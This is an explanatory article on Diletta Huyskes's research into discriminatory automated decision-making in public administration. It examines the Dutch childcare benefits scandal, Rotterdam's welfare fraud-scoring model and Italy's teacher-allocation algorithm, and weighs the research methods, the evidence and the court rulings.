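# Diletta Huyskes's research on algorithmic discrimination in public administration

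## What Huyskes studies and how

Diletta Huyskes is a researcher at the University of Milan who studies how public authorities come to use automated decision-making (ADM) and how these systems discriminate. ADM is the use of software, from simple coded rules to machine learning, to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or which claimant an inspector visits. Huyskes's doctoral thesis, finished in May 2025, compares the Netherlands and Italy. The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and an Italian ministry's algorithm sent teachers to schools far from those they had requested. Huyskes argues that the harm starts in institutions and their history before it appears in software.

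### Career and roles

Huyskes came to the subject from philosophy. An early CV on the site of NASP, a graduate-school network, lists a bachelor's degree from Milan and a 2020 master's degree from Leiden University, with a thesis on AI and gender bias. Huyskes then took a doctorate in sociology at Milan, within the NASP network. Huyskes now works in philosophy again, as a postdoctoral researcher on the project "Towards a Decolonized Artificial Intelligence" at PHILTECH, Milan's Centre for Philosophy and Technology, and is also an affiliated researcher at Utrecht University's Data School.

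Huyskes did much of this work outside universities. In 2021 she worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, where her job included making ethical recommendations on the local administration's digital projects. From 2019 to 2024 she was active in Privacy Network, an Italian digital-rights association, where she led the advocacy and policy team and co-founded the Automated Administration Observatory, which maps the algorithms that Italian central administrations use. In 2023 she co-founded Immanence. According to a speaker biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, Immanence helps build digital technologies and assesses their social impacts and risks.

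### Coded rules and machine learning

The oldest ADM systems follow rules that people wrote in advance. According to Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government*, automated decisions in the Netherlands go back almost half a century, to a vehicle registry that the government introduced to automate the motor vehicle tax. Under such a rule, the registered owner of a petrol car of a given weight might owe a given sum each quarter. Anyone with a copy of the rule can calculate the bill by hand and check it against the law. The bill can still be wrong if the registry names the wrong owner, and because Dutch government systems now exchange data, an error in one office's records can lead another office to make a wrong decision.

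*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) examines welfare systems that use risk scoring, which gives each person a number meant to estimate how likely they are to commit fraud, so that officials can investigate those with the highest scores. Banks use similar scores to predict who will repay a loan. With machine learning, a program derives the scoring rule from records of past borrowers instead of a person writing it. The program finds the combinations of features that went with default, gives each feature a weight, and uses the weights to score the next applicant. A learned model can treat a group worse without anyone having intended it. If past investigators looked hardest at one kind of household, the records contain more known offenders from that kind of household, and the program cannot distinguish closer investigation from more frequent offending.

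Huyskes gives less weight than European law does to the distinction between rule-based systems and machine learning. Most of the Italian systems use basic formulas and coded rules. AI Watch, a European Commission survey of AI in the public sector, counted such systems as AI, but Huyskes reads the EU's AI Act as excluding them from its definition. A study limited to machine learning would therefore leave out most of the systems Italian offices use. It would also leave out the harm that a short, easily understood rule can cause when nobody outside the office knows it exists.

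### Following the actors

Huyskes works in the tradition of social constructivism, which explains a technology by the people, interests and negotiations that shaped it. Sociologists such as Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed the approach in the 1980s. Constructivists ask who wanted a technology, what they thought it was for and who had no say in it, and they treat the result as one of several possible outcomes. Feminist scholars of technology applied the method to gender, asking whose work and whose idea of a household the designers had in mind.

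In practice, the researcher "follows the actors". In *The Machinery of Government*, a 2025 article on Italy, Huyskes takes as a model Cynthia Cockburn and Susan Ormrod's 1993 book on the microwave oven. Cockburn and Ormrod traced the oven from the factory to the shop. They asked the designers, engineers and workers what they meant it to do, then turned to the legislators who regulated its manufacture and sale and the sales staff who had to persuade customers to buy it. The microwave also appears in the subtitle of Huyskes's 2024 book, *Tecnologia della rivoluzione*, which refers to progress and social struggles "from the microwave to artificial intelligence".

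In a welfare office, the chain of actors might run from the politician who promised to cut fraud, through the department that ordered a system and the supplier that built it, to the caseworker who sees a score on a screen. Huyskes's working hypothesis was that the culture of the organisations that decide to use algorithms could explain that use. She also draws on organisational scholar Wanda Orlikowski's point that a technology's effects depend on what people do with it once they have it. For example, a welfare office could in principle respond to the same score by sending a family a social worker or a fraud inspector.

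Huyskes's constructivist approach still allows that it matters whether a clerk or a computer applies a policy. The article draws on Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who in 2002 described how large public agencies moved from "street-level" bureaucracy, where an official at a counter uses judgement, to "screen-level" and then "system-level" bureaucracy, where the judgement is already built into the software. On this account, automation moves discretion away from the person a citizen could argue with, and a constructivist asks who received it.

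### Two meanings of "black box"

The phrase "black box" has two senses in this literature. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale revived it in *The Black Box Society* (2015) to describe systems whose workings the public cannot see or understand. A program scores someone, and nobody outside the organisation can find out how. With the most complex models, even the developers may struggle to find out. Pasquale worried that no one could then inspect the system for bias. Many researchers have since looked for mostly technical solutions, in the form of models that people can interpret or that produce explanations with their results.

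Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, had used the phrase "black box" since 1987 in a sense that doesn't depend on difficult mathematics. For Latour, a technology becomes a black box once it runs well enough that people attend only to what goes in and what comes out, and lose sight of the quarrels over its design and the interests of its sponsors. He put this as a paradox: "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become". A household electricity meter would qualify, because hardly anyone asks who decided what it should measure, even though an engineer could easily explain how it works. To open this kind of box, a researcher has to reconstruct such decisions, not just get access to the code.

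In the article, Huyskes sides with Latour and argues that scholars and journalists have grown so used to impenetrable algorithms that they let the officials who should ensure transparency use the system's complexity as an excuse. She uses the term "institutional black-boxing" for the way an administration hides who decided what, even when the software is simple. For example, a ministry can keep the public from learning who chose a simple formula for placing teachers, and why.

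Latour's idea of the black box only partly fits Huyskes's research. In his account, the box closes because the machine works and people stop asking questions about it. The Italian teacher system failed in public and ended up in court, so success can't explain why its box stays closed. Huyskes attributes this to reluctant officials and to suppliers who understand the product better than their clients do. The Dutch material also requires Pasquale's meaning of the term, because the fraud-scoring algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used drew on 315 variables, and knowing who commissioned it doesn't show how it combined them.

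### The thesis

In her thesis, *Constructing Automated Societies*, Huyskes examines which social, cultural and institutional factors shape the design and use of ADM in public services. According to the abstract, she uses case studies that draw on interviews, ethnographic methods and documents. There was reason to pair these two countries because European surveys place both among the leading users of AI in the public sector, yet they differ a good deal in how much they disclose. Italy has many systems but ranks low in the EU's index of digitalisation.

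The first empirical part covers Dutch welfare and the childcare benefits scandal. Huyskes uses it to develop the concept of network determinism, the institutional practice of judging people by statistical patterns and correlations with others, which the abstract compares to eugenics and older systems for classifying people. The second part covers Italy's failed teacher-allocation algorithm, from which Huyskes develops the idea of institutional black-boxing. In a third part, Huyskes compares the two countries and concludes that officials in both increasingly defer responsibility to automated systems, which weakens accountability.

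The Dutch part of the comparison centres on fraud detection with statistical models and the Italian part on the placement of staff by coded rules, so the cases differ in country, policy field and type of software. Where Dutch and Italian officials behave differently, these cases alone are not enough to establish which of the three made the difference. The finding that officials in both countries shift responsibility onto the system is better supported, because the settings have so little in common. Huyskes writes in the article that case-study research need not aim at comparison, and that its strength is access to the specifics of a situation in its real-life context.

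Huyskes's project was originally called "Technofeminism in practice", and the plan under that title is still in NASP's *Students Cohorts*. It took its framework from the sociologist Judy Wajcman, who formulated technofeminism in 2004 as a summary and critique of earlier work on gender and technology. Huyskes proposed to look at the design stage of public-sector systems and to study the people and values behind the algorithms instead of the algorithms themselves. In the plan, Huyskes objected that most proposed solutions, including those under discussion for the future AI Act, went no further than cleaning up data and making technical repairs, and so didn't hold the people who had made the choices responsible.

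The final thesis kept the two countries and the preference for studying people over code. Its emphasis moved from designers to the institutions that employ or hire them, and gender, which had given the plan its title, became one theme among several, alongside race and administrative culture. Practical difficulties probably contributed to this change. A study of design needs designers who will talk, and in Italy many of the people Huyskes approached never replied. Huyskes treated the lack of access as evidence about the institutions, which suits a thesis about institutions far better than one about design.

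Her later work extends the argument to systems that move between places. In *Travelling ML Models Across Different Socio-Technical Contexts and Purposes*, Huyskes, Sapignoli and Primiero (2025) start from the constructivist premise that a machine-learning model reflects the data and design choices of the setting it came from. If that is right, a city that buys a model from elsewhere also takes on the assumptions built into it. The paper sets out four scenarios for what happens when someone transfers a model to another setting or purpose.

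### What the evidence can show

Huyskes's conclusions rest on four main kinds of material. For the Netherlands, a large part of the work is case reconstruction, piecing together the history of a system from existing scholarship, technical documents, press investigations and interviews with officials and experts. A reconstruction can establish which policy came first, who commissioned the software and what purpose they gave for it. It is less reliable on causes. An old policy debate may closely resemble a new system without having influenced it, so a historian would want a specification, a memo or a witness to prove the link.

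The second source is the list of variables that a system uses. van Schie and colleagues examined Rotterdam's list, which a city alderman had made public in a letter, for the social norms built into it, a method called category analysis. Such a list shows what an authority chose to look at. It also reveals proxies, variables that stand in for others, as language-course attendance can stand in for migration background. The great advantage of this method is that anyone with the list can use it before the system goes into service, whereas a statistical audit usually requires a working model and data to run through it. Outsiders may have to wait even longer for an audit, as the journalists of Lighthouse Reports did when they needed nearly two years to obtain the material for their test of the Rotterdam model. But a list doesn't show how the model combines its variables, and even a ranking by importance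 only indicates how much each variable affects the model's results, not whether it raises or lowers a person's score.

For Italy, Huyskes held 14 interviews between 2022 and 2024 and observed seven conferences, workshops and policy meetings. Interviews can show what officials know about their own systems, what they fear and how they talk about blame, but not how common any of this is. Huyskes started from three well-placed contacts and found others through referrals, and 21 of the 35 people she first identified did not take part. She calls the informants a representative sample, but they cannot be one in the statistical sense.

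The last kind of evidence is replies to freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are legal demands that a public body disclose documents it holds. A reply is good evidence of what an administration will admit to having and how it treats someone who asks. A refusal is harder to interpret, since the office may be protecting a document or hiding that it has none. Privacy Network sent the requests as part of a campaign to map public algorithms and make them transparent to citizens. Huyskes discloses this in the article and adds that the advocacy work influenced the choice of Italy as a case and helped her find and approach informants. It may also have put some officials off, though nobody has tested that.

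None of this material measures error rates across groups. To do that for a fraud system, a researcher would calculate the share of honest claimants in each group whom the system wrongly flagged. Suppose, with invented figures, that it flags 150 of 1,000 honest claimants with a migration background and 50 of 1,000 without one. The false positive rates are then 15 and 5 percent, so honest claimants in the first group are three times as likely to be flagged. The calculation requires individual scores, each person's group and a reliable finding on who was honest, which is hard to get when officials mainly investigate people with high scores. Some claims of discrimination don't require this calculation. If a system counts nationality as a sign of fraud, the rule itself treats people unequally. But error rates are needed to establish how much more often one group is harmed, or whether the software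 treated people worse than caseworkers did before it.

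## Dutch welfare: the childcare benefits scandal and the Rotterdam fraud algorithm

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The benefits division of the tax authority, known as Toeslagen, has run the scheme since 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit covers 33.3 percent of the cost for high-income families and up to 96 percent for low-income families. Toeslagen pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so a family can end up owing money without having done anything wrong.

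Paying before checking also left the scheme open to abuse. From 2011 politicians pressed Toeslagen to focus on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. This history comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

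### The risk classification model

In April 2013 Toeslagen began using a "risk classification model" on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefit. It stopped in November 2019, according to a November 2021 government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Officially, the model was meant to protect applicants from mistakes as well as to prevent misuse.

The developers started from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The score was the sum of points from several dozen weighted risk factors. Toeslagen approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who received no explanation of the score. Because Toeslagen selected applications by rank, some families would be sent for review even in a month with few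 errors.

One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and Amnesty found that it raised the scores of people without Dutch nationality. The government told Amnesty in August 2021 that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this because a yes-or-no question about citizenship still sorts applicants by nationality. The government's reply is also hard to reconcile with its earlier position. The data protection authority had called this use of nationality discriminatory, and in a letter to parliament the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021) recalled having endorsed the authority's conclusions in July 2020.

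The authority found three breaches of privacy law. Toeslagen had kept data it did not need on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. It had used nationality in the risk model, although a less intrusive check would have been enough. It had also used nationality to search for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two practices discriminatory as well as unlawful, because the unequal treatment was out of proportion to its aim. Nationality can be relevant to benefits, since a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but this does not make it relevant to a claimant's honesty.

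The tax authority had at first denied much of this. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected both statements in April 2019. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as the IT news site Computable reported. Officials had also used the risk scores more widely than the ministry told parliament in December 2021.

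### From a high score to a debt

A high score stopped the payment before anyone had found an error. According to a tax authority planning document, *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen*, the applicant received no advance but could still prove entitlement, for example by bringing papers to a counter. Amnesty International describes a much harsher practice, in which officials asked parents for more evidence and then refused to tell them what was missing or wrong. An official could label a parent a fraudster for even a small mistake. Toeslagen could reclaim everything it had paid if the childcare contract was missing a signature.

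Poorer families faced the largest repayments because the benefit covered more of their childcare costs. On a childcare bill of €12,000, a family on the top rate of 96 percent would have received €11,520, and a high-income family on 33.3 percent about €4,000. If Toeslagen reclaimed everything, the poorer family owed nearly three times as much. A parent with a fraud label who owed more than €3,000 received, without any check, a second label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out repayment in instalments. Toeslagen had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

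Estimates of the number of victims differ because they cover different groups. Bouwmeester (2023) writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that the tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. According to an estimate in a University of Antwerp summary, Toeslagen unlawfully told 35,000 parents to repay everything. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. None of these figures is the number of people the model selected, and Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

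The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary investigation. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had received the money, but others faced a wait of years. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum did not redress the discrimination itself.

The tax authority also kept a register of fraud suspicions about particular people, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which was separate from the model that scored every application. FSV entries included nationality, donations to mosques and remarks about a "non-western appearance". In their overview of discriminatory Dutch systems, van Schie and colleagues list the 26,000 wrongly accused people under FSV, but that figure is for the childcare benefits scandal as a whole, not for the register alone.

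### Network determinism

In her thesis, Huyskes uses these events to develop the idea of network determinism, or judging people by correlation. She treats it as institutional discrimination that works through machine learning. The risk model fits this description well because it scored parents by how closely their applications resembled other people's incorrect ones, and payment stopped before anyone had looked at what the parent had done.

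A case without machine learning fits network determinism even better. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials used a database search to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. If network determinism covers this case, as it seems it should, it can't require machine learning. The practice would then be older than the software, which is what Huyskes argues about discrimination in general.

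Huyskes's comparison with eugenics holds for the method of classification but not for the aims. Eugenicists measured and ranked people by traits they believed were hereditary, in order to influence who had children. Toeslagen also involved inferring a person's character from a category, but it had no theory of heredity and no programme to control reproduction. In their paper on machine-learning models that move between settings, Huyskes and colleagues draw on Rachel Adams's argument that AI's emphasis on abstraction and objectivity partly grew out of eugenicist traditions. Adams also connects AI with the counting and classifying of people under colonial rule. There is a direct historical link too, since Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation.

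Insurers and doctors also judge individuals by data about similar people, and few people would call this discrimination. The Dutch case differs partly because nationality was treated as a sign of risk and partly because of what followed. Bouwmeester compares the scandal with Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, in which a simple algorithm matched welfare payments against past tax returns and raised debts automatically. Because the calculation was wrong, about 470,000 people faced wrongful debt collection. Harsh recovery rules and weak checks on officials can harm many people even without a model that predicts who is dishonest, and network determinism is more useful for explaining who was harmed in the Netherlands.

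### Did the model come from a bank?

Huyskes and colleagues also write that a private company first developed the model to assess credit risk in banking, and that the tax authority then repurposed it to look for benefit fraud. They use it as their example of function creep, the use of a system for something other than its original purpose. Their only reference for this history is "Huyskes 2025", which is missing from their bibliography.

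Official accounts describe the model differently. According to the November 2021 letter to parliament, it was developed specifically for rent and childcare benefit. Koemans, a manager at the consultancy Deloitte, described the work under oath to a parliamentary inquiry (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). Toeslagen hired Deloitte on 26 April 2013 to help make an existing benefits model "self-learning". The consultants joined a team of usually four Toeslagen analysts and worked on the tax authority's computers. They used training cases to estimate a statistical model, then applied it to all the applications.

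So a private company did work on the model, but on a version already meant for benefits. The Rotterdam case may explain the confusion. The consultancy Accenture built that city's model using risk scoring, which van Schie and colleagues describe as a method banks often use, but using this method doesn't mean the model came from a bank. Koemans understood that a version of the benefits model existed before Deloitte arrived. Its early history is less clear, but none of these accounts suggests that it began as a credit-scoring model.

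Huyskes's broader argument doesn't depend on the claim and may be stronger without it. If officials had a model made for their own purpose, they can't blame the harm on assumptions that came with a bank's product. Koemans's testimony also shows how it could become unclear whether the client or the contractor was responsible. Deloitte's assignment contained no requirements on data protection, which the consultants left to Toeslagen. Koemans knew that an outside party had carried out a privacy assessment but never saw the result. There were very few written progress reports, and Koemans knew of no design document setting out what the model should do.

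### The Rotterdam algorithm

Rotterdam decided in 2017 to take a data-driven approach to welfare and hired Accenture to automate the search for people who were not entitled to their benefits. Accenture trained a machine-learning model on known fraud cases. Its 315 variables included age, neighbourhood and number of children, but also hobbies, perseverance and caseworkers' opinions of how well someone handled pressure. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city selected roughly the highest-scoring 10 percent for investigation.

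Van Schie and colleagues point out that the list has no variables for how much welfare a person received or whether they met the legal conditions for it. Few variables describe behaviour. Several record good reasons for not working or for missing an appointment, such as illness or caring for a relative, and the authors object that some of these raised a person's score.

The model was also inaccurate. Lighthouse Reports journalists, drawing on the city's internal audit documents, described its accuracy as "little better than random sampling". Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 recipients have broken the rules. Investigating 1,000 people chosen at random would then uncover about 50 offenders. If a slightly better model chose the 1,000, investigators might find 60, and the other 940 people would be investigated for nothing. In a story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished,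 one woman told the reporters about three investigations in one year. Another woman, who had set up support groups for women on welfare, had also been a victim of the childcare benefits scandal.

### How a proxy survives deletion

Van Schie and colleagues focused their category analysis on the variables about gender, family, health and migration. The table below shows some of them and how important each is to the model's results. Age, the most important variable, has a value of 100.

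| Variable | Importance | Removed by the city in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the person received a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Sex (woman) | 9.90 | Yes |
| Completed language course | 4.18 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |

The city removed sex and the language variables but kept age at first childbirth, which had counted for slightly more than sex. The system calculated this age by subtracting the oldest child's age from the mother's.

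Suppose the field for age at first childbirth is empty for men and for women without children. Any number in it then identifies a mother, and a low number someone who became a mother young. If past investigators had looked hardest at young mothers, the training data would link low numbers with fraud. A program could learn that link and keep giving young mothers higher scores, even without a column for sex. The field would be only a partial proxy for sex, since it couldn't separate childless women from men. Neighbourhood could similarly be a proxy for the deleted language variables wherever people with a migration background live close together. Something similar happened in the tax authority's model, where removing one indicator changed the effect of related indicators.

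It is unclear how much the shortened list was ever used, because van Schie and colleagues give two dates for the end of the system. In their abstract, they write that Rotterdam discontinued it in 2023, after the Lighthouse investigation, but in their overview table and conclusion they give the period of use as 2018 to 2021. They cite no city decision for either year. The earlier date is more likely to be right for the scoring itself, because it is given as part of the period of use and the alderman's letter of August 2021 was already a response to recommendations about the model. The later date coincides with the publication of the Lighthouse story in March 2023, but the story can't have ended the scoring if the scoring ended in 2021.

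### Who scored highest?

Van Schie and colleagues infer from the list that the city saw the greatest risk in women with a migration background who had become mothers young and had more children than average. The importance values can't establish this, because they don't show whether a variable raised or lowered the score. Having more children might have lowered it, and age could have mattered most because older people scored higher.

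The argument relies on tests by Lighthouse Reports for the direction of these effects. The journalists obtained the model from the city and ran it on anonymised data about residents. They also changed the risk indicators to test particular scenarios. A test of this kind can compare the scores of two profiles that differ only in their command of Dutch. The difference is the effect of language on the score for a person with those other characteristics, and it may be larger or smaller for someone else.

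The journalists found that a non-Dutch mother in financial difficulty had one of the highest risk scores, and that the score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. This supports the authors' reading much better than the list does. But since command of Dutch changed the score, the journalists had probably tested a version that still contained the language variables, so their findings don't show how a model without them would have scored the same woman. There is good reason to expect that the proxy would survive the removal of those variables, but nobody has measured whether it does.

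### The history behind the variables

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the model continued a much older way of judging people on welfare. From the 1970s, Dutch governments cut back the welfare state and increasingly tied benefits to a person's efforts to find work. Someone who didn't meet the conditions could now look like a cheat. Municipalities took on more responsibility for social assistance, while the national government urged them to reduce the number of recipients.

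Policy on migrants in the 1960s and 1970s aimed to preserve minority cultures, but politicians later called multiculturalism a failure and demanded integration through work and education. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Muslim women were often presented in public debate as victims of their own culture. Welfare states had also long treated households with a male breadwinner as the norm and scrutinised the morals of mothers who lived outside them.

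The authors rely on the historian Schields for the connection between race and family. Her *Science of Reform and Retrenchment* (2023) traces it to publicly funded research of the 1970s on Surinamese and Antillean families, which associated Black kinship with single motherhood and dependence on welfare. On this account, officials could treat people differently by race while talking only about family life. Officials in the childcare benefits scandal went further and called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

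Rotterdam's variables clearly resemble this history, but many of them also have a more ordinary explanation. The amount of social assistance a person can receive depends partly on the household, so a welfare office already has records of partners and children. Accenture may have used whatever was in the files. The history would then help to explain why the city collected such information, but it wouldn't show that the designers shared the old prejudices. *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026), a qualitative study of Rotterdam's welfare system, looks at the benefit recipients and frontline officials whom a list of variables leaves out.

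Age at first childbirth is harder to explain this way. A welfare office doesn't need it to pay a benefit, and somebody had to decide to calculate it from two other ages. The analysts may have generated many such combinations without thinking much about any of them. Still, of all the variables in the table, it is the best evidence that somebody thought the age at which a woman became a mother might help predict fraud.

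## Italy: interviews, information requests and the teacher-allocation algorithm

In Italy, Huyskes relied mainly on what officials were willing to tell her. For *The Machinery of Government*, she interviewed 14 people, including civil servants, legal experts, technologists and staff of companies that supply public offices. Her first three contacts had taken part in public automation projects or overseen them. At some of the events she observed, she was a stakeholder as well as a researcher.

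About half of the interview quotations in the article come from two people, one at the data protection authority and one at a state-controlled technology company. Both were well placed to observe the work of many offices. But Huyskes attributes none of the quotations to an official of the education ministry, whose teacher-allocation algorithm is the article's main case.

### The Automated Administration Observatory

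Huyskes's FOI replies come from the Automated Administration Observatory, a Privacy Network project she co-founded. Its members send requests to central administrations they suspect of using algorithms to deliver public services, and publish their findings as an online map. The list in Huyskes's article covers the main systems active up to 3 September 2024.

A list made this way is a minimum count, because it leaves out any system that nobody has reported or that an office denies having. One large government agency replied that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems" and so had nothing to share. Huyskes points out that a computer system can contain several algorithms. The agency may have been evasive or may not have understood the question. Huyskes doesn't name it, so readers can't follow this up.

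It isn't clear how much automation there is to map in Italian public administration. The European survey AI Watch placed Italy among the leading adopters, but Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, try to explain why Italian offices use such systems so little. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a system.

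### Six reasons for secrecy

Huyskes finds six causes of the secrecy, and the first is the law. A 2013 decree lets an office refuse a request in order to protect any of seven public interests, from national security to the orderly conduct of inspections. The person asking hasn't seen the document, so they can't judge whether the danger is real. Several offices also refused to give Privacy Network their data protection impact assessments, the risk studies that EU privacy law requires for some projects, saying that these contained personal data. The informant at the data protection authority said that offices could black out the personal data, and that many refuse because they never did the assessment.

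The second cause is lack of awareness and skill. According to the same informant, many administrations buy software without realising that it contains an algorithm. Someone who had worked for the social security agency told Huyskes that public offices hire lawyers and economists but not computer scientists. This makes them dependent on private suppliers, which is the third cause. Usually a company proposes a product, and an office rarely identifies the need itself. Once an office has outsourced the work, it has little reason to hire people who understand it, and it is in a weaker position when the next contract comes up.

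The fourth cause is the lack of a strategy. Huyskes read the national AI strategy and found plans for investment, but nothing on how offices should govern their systems or monitor the effects on society. She also gives the example of 3-I, a state-owned company that was supposed to pool the IT services of the national institutes for social security, workplace accidents and statistics. The government promised it in 2021, and three years later it still wasn't operating.

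The last two causes are avoidance of blame and bureaucratic resistance. A lawyer told Huyskes that what may be a human error gets "hidden behind the system". An informant in the prime minister's technical office described decision-makers who prefer things as they are, partly because they fear losing control.

Some of the six explain secrecy better than others. Resistance to new technology could explain why an office has few algorithms, but not why it conceals the ones it has. Ignorance and avoidance of blame also conflict, because officials can't deliberately hide an algorithm they don't know about. Huyskes calls the secrecy "at least partially" intentional. Her interviews contain evidence of both ignorance and avoidance of blame, but can't establish which is more common. The difference matters because training would help an office that doesn't understand its software but would do little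 about one that is avoiding questions.

### How the teacher placements went wrong

In 2015 the Italian government passed a school reform known as the Buona Scuola ("good school"), which included a plan to give permanent posts to about 100,000 teachers on insecure contracts. The education ministry used an algorithm to place them. In 2016 it used another automated procedure to transfer teachers who already had permanent posts. Huyskes describes the two procedures as if they were one. She quotes a court's technical report that called the software "confusing" and "redundant" and found that it was written in two programming languages, one of them very old. Her source is a newspaper article about the transfers, so the description may not apply to the 2015 software.

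Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, describes the 2015 procedure in *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019). Teachers submitted one application ranking every province in the country. In phase B the ministry filled vacancies in the regular staff, and in phase C it filled extra posts meant to widen what schools could teach and to cover short absences. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Scuola, algoritmo segreto per spostare insegnanti precari*, 71,000 applicants waited for the results on the night of 1 September, and about 9,000 received an offer. The system used a teacher's preferences first and then the score.

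The teachers who took the ministry to court had done well enough to get posts in phase B, but the posts were in distant provinces, in lower secondary schools they hadn't chosen and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, colleagues with lower scores got the posts they wanted in their home province.

The order of the phases could have caused this even if the software had worked perfectly. Suppose that Anna and Bruno both want to stay in Bari and that Anna has the higher score. In phase B the only vacancy is in Milan, and Anna gets it. When a post opens in Bari in phase C, it goes to Bruno because Anna has already been placed. Anna ends up 900 kilometres from home despite her higher score, although the program has followed its instructions at each step. The order of the phases can't explain everything, though. By law the ministry had to go through each teacher's provinces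 in order of preference, and the court found that the results appeared to conflict with this.

Bad data may also have contributed to the errors. Galetta, in *Decisión administrativa algorítmica discriminatoria y datos*, describes the algorithm as a series of simple if-then rules and attributes the errors largely to its input data. Vacancy records were sometimes wrong or out of date, and there were mistakes in the records of teachers' training. A program of this kind processes incorrect entries the same way as correct ones, so it can repeat an error thousands of times.

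Losing a post to someone with a lower score also doesn't prove an error. The website Unid Professional, in *Procedura mobilità docenti*, reports that Italy's Court of Cassation accepted transfer rules that put another criterion ahead of the score. In such cases the teacher's complaint is about the rule, which better software wouldn't change.

### What the courts decided

Huyskes writes that the courts criticised the ministry for leaving decisions to an algorithm without human oversight. The regional administrative court in Rome, TAR Lazio, did so, but the Consiglio di Stato's April 2019 ruling on the 2015 hiring was much more favourable to automation. The judges wrote that officials should in principle be encouraged to let a computer reach the final decision in a large, standardised procedure with objective criteria, because this saves time and removes the risk of a careless or dishonest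 official.

The teachers still won their case before the Consiglio di Stato, which treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in another language. It held that citizens and judges must therefore be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. Officials must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it. The ministry had done none of this. Nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and the judges held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. The ministry had already corrected these teachers' placements after an interim order in 2017.

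TAR Lazio was stricter about the 2016 transfers. In 2018 it ruled against the ministry for leaving them to an algorithm that was "still unknown", with no administrative work by officials. It considered the transfers again in its *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), a case brought by teachers whom the ministry had moved to areas they hadn't asked for or had listed only as a last resort. According to an editor's note to that judgment, the Consiglio di Stato seemed partly to disagree.

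In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the higher court, the Consiglio di Stato, upheld the 2018 result but replaced the reasoning, and advised caution with the lower court's Orwellian comparisons. The judges drew three principles from European law. People have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A human being must be able to check and overrule the decision, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The judges also held that supplier confidentiality does not excuse secrecy, because a company that provides software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

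That last point has since weakened. *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* (Benelli, 2025) collects the later rulings. In 2023 the Consiglio di Stato repeated that an algorithm must be knowable, non-discriminatory and open to review by a judge, with a public body responsible for the decision. But in a 2025 ruling that also dealt with public procurement, it accepted that an administration may buy proprietary software and leave the rights with the supplier, who can then refuse outsiders access to the source code. The judges distinguished software that takes a decision from software that only supports a human one, which gives an office that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to describe its system as support.

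The 2025 ruling fits Huyskes's account of private interests well, except that it lets the administration choose how to acquire software, within legal criteria. A public office's decision therefore first allows the supplier to keep its software secret.

Individual claims have continued for years. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023) published a ruling in favour of a teacher who had challenged the 2016 transfers and the algorithm used for them.

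### Later algorithms and the release of the code

The ministry kept using automation after these defeats. Since 2020 it has used a program to assign teachers on short-term contracts. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system* describes a basic flaw. After the program fills a vacancy, it doesn't put the unsuccessful candidates back on the list for the next one. A teacher with 80 points who loses a post to someone with 90 is treated as having dropped out, so a colleague with 60 points can take the next post.

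As in 2015, the order in which officials ran the procedures also caused problems. In July 2023 the union Cub Scuola complained that the ministry planned to fill about 50,000 permanent posts and more than 170,000 temporary ones almost simultaneously, so teachers who got permanent posts would still be on the list for temporary ones and would block places that others needed (ANSA, *Cub Scuola, assurdo l'algoritmo per entrate in ruolo e supplenze*, 2023).

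In 2022 Privacy Network sent the ministry two FOI requests about "the algorithm's functioning", and the ministry released full documentation, including the code. Huyskes calls this "unprecedented in Italy". She suggests that public scrutiny and the memory of the scandal may have made the ministry more open.

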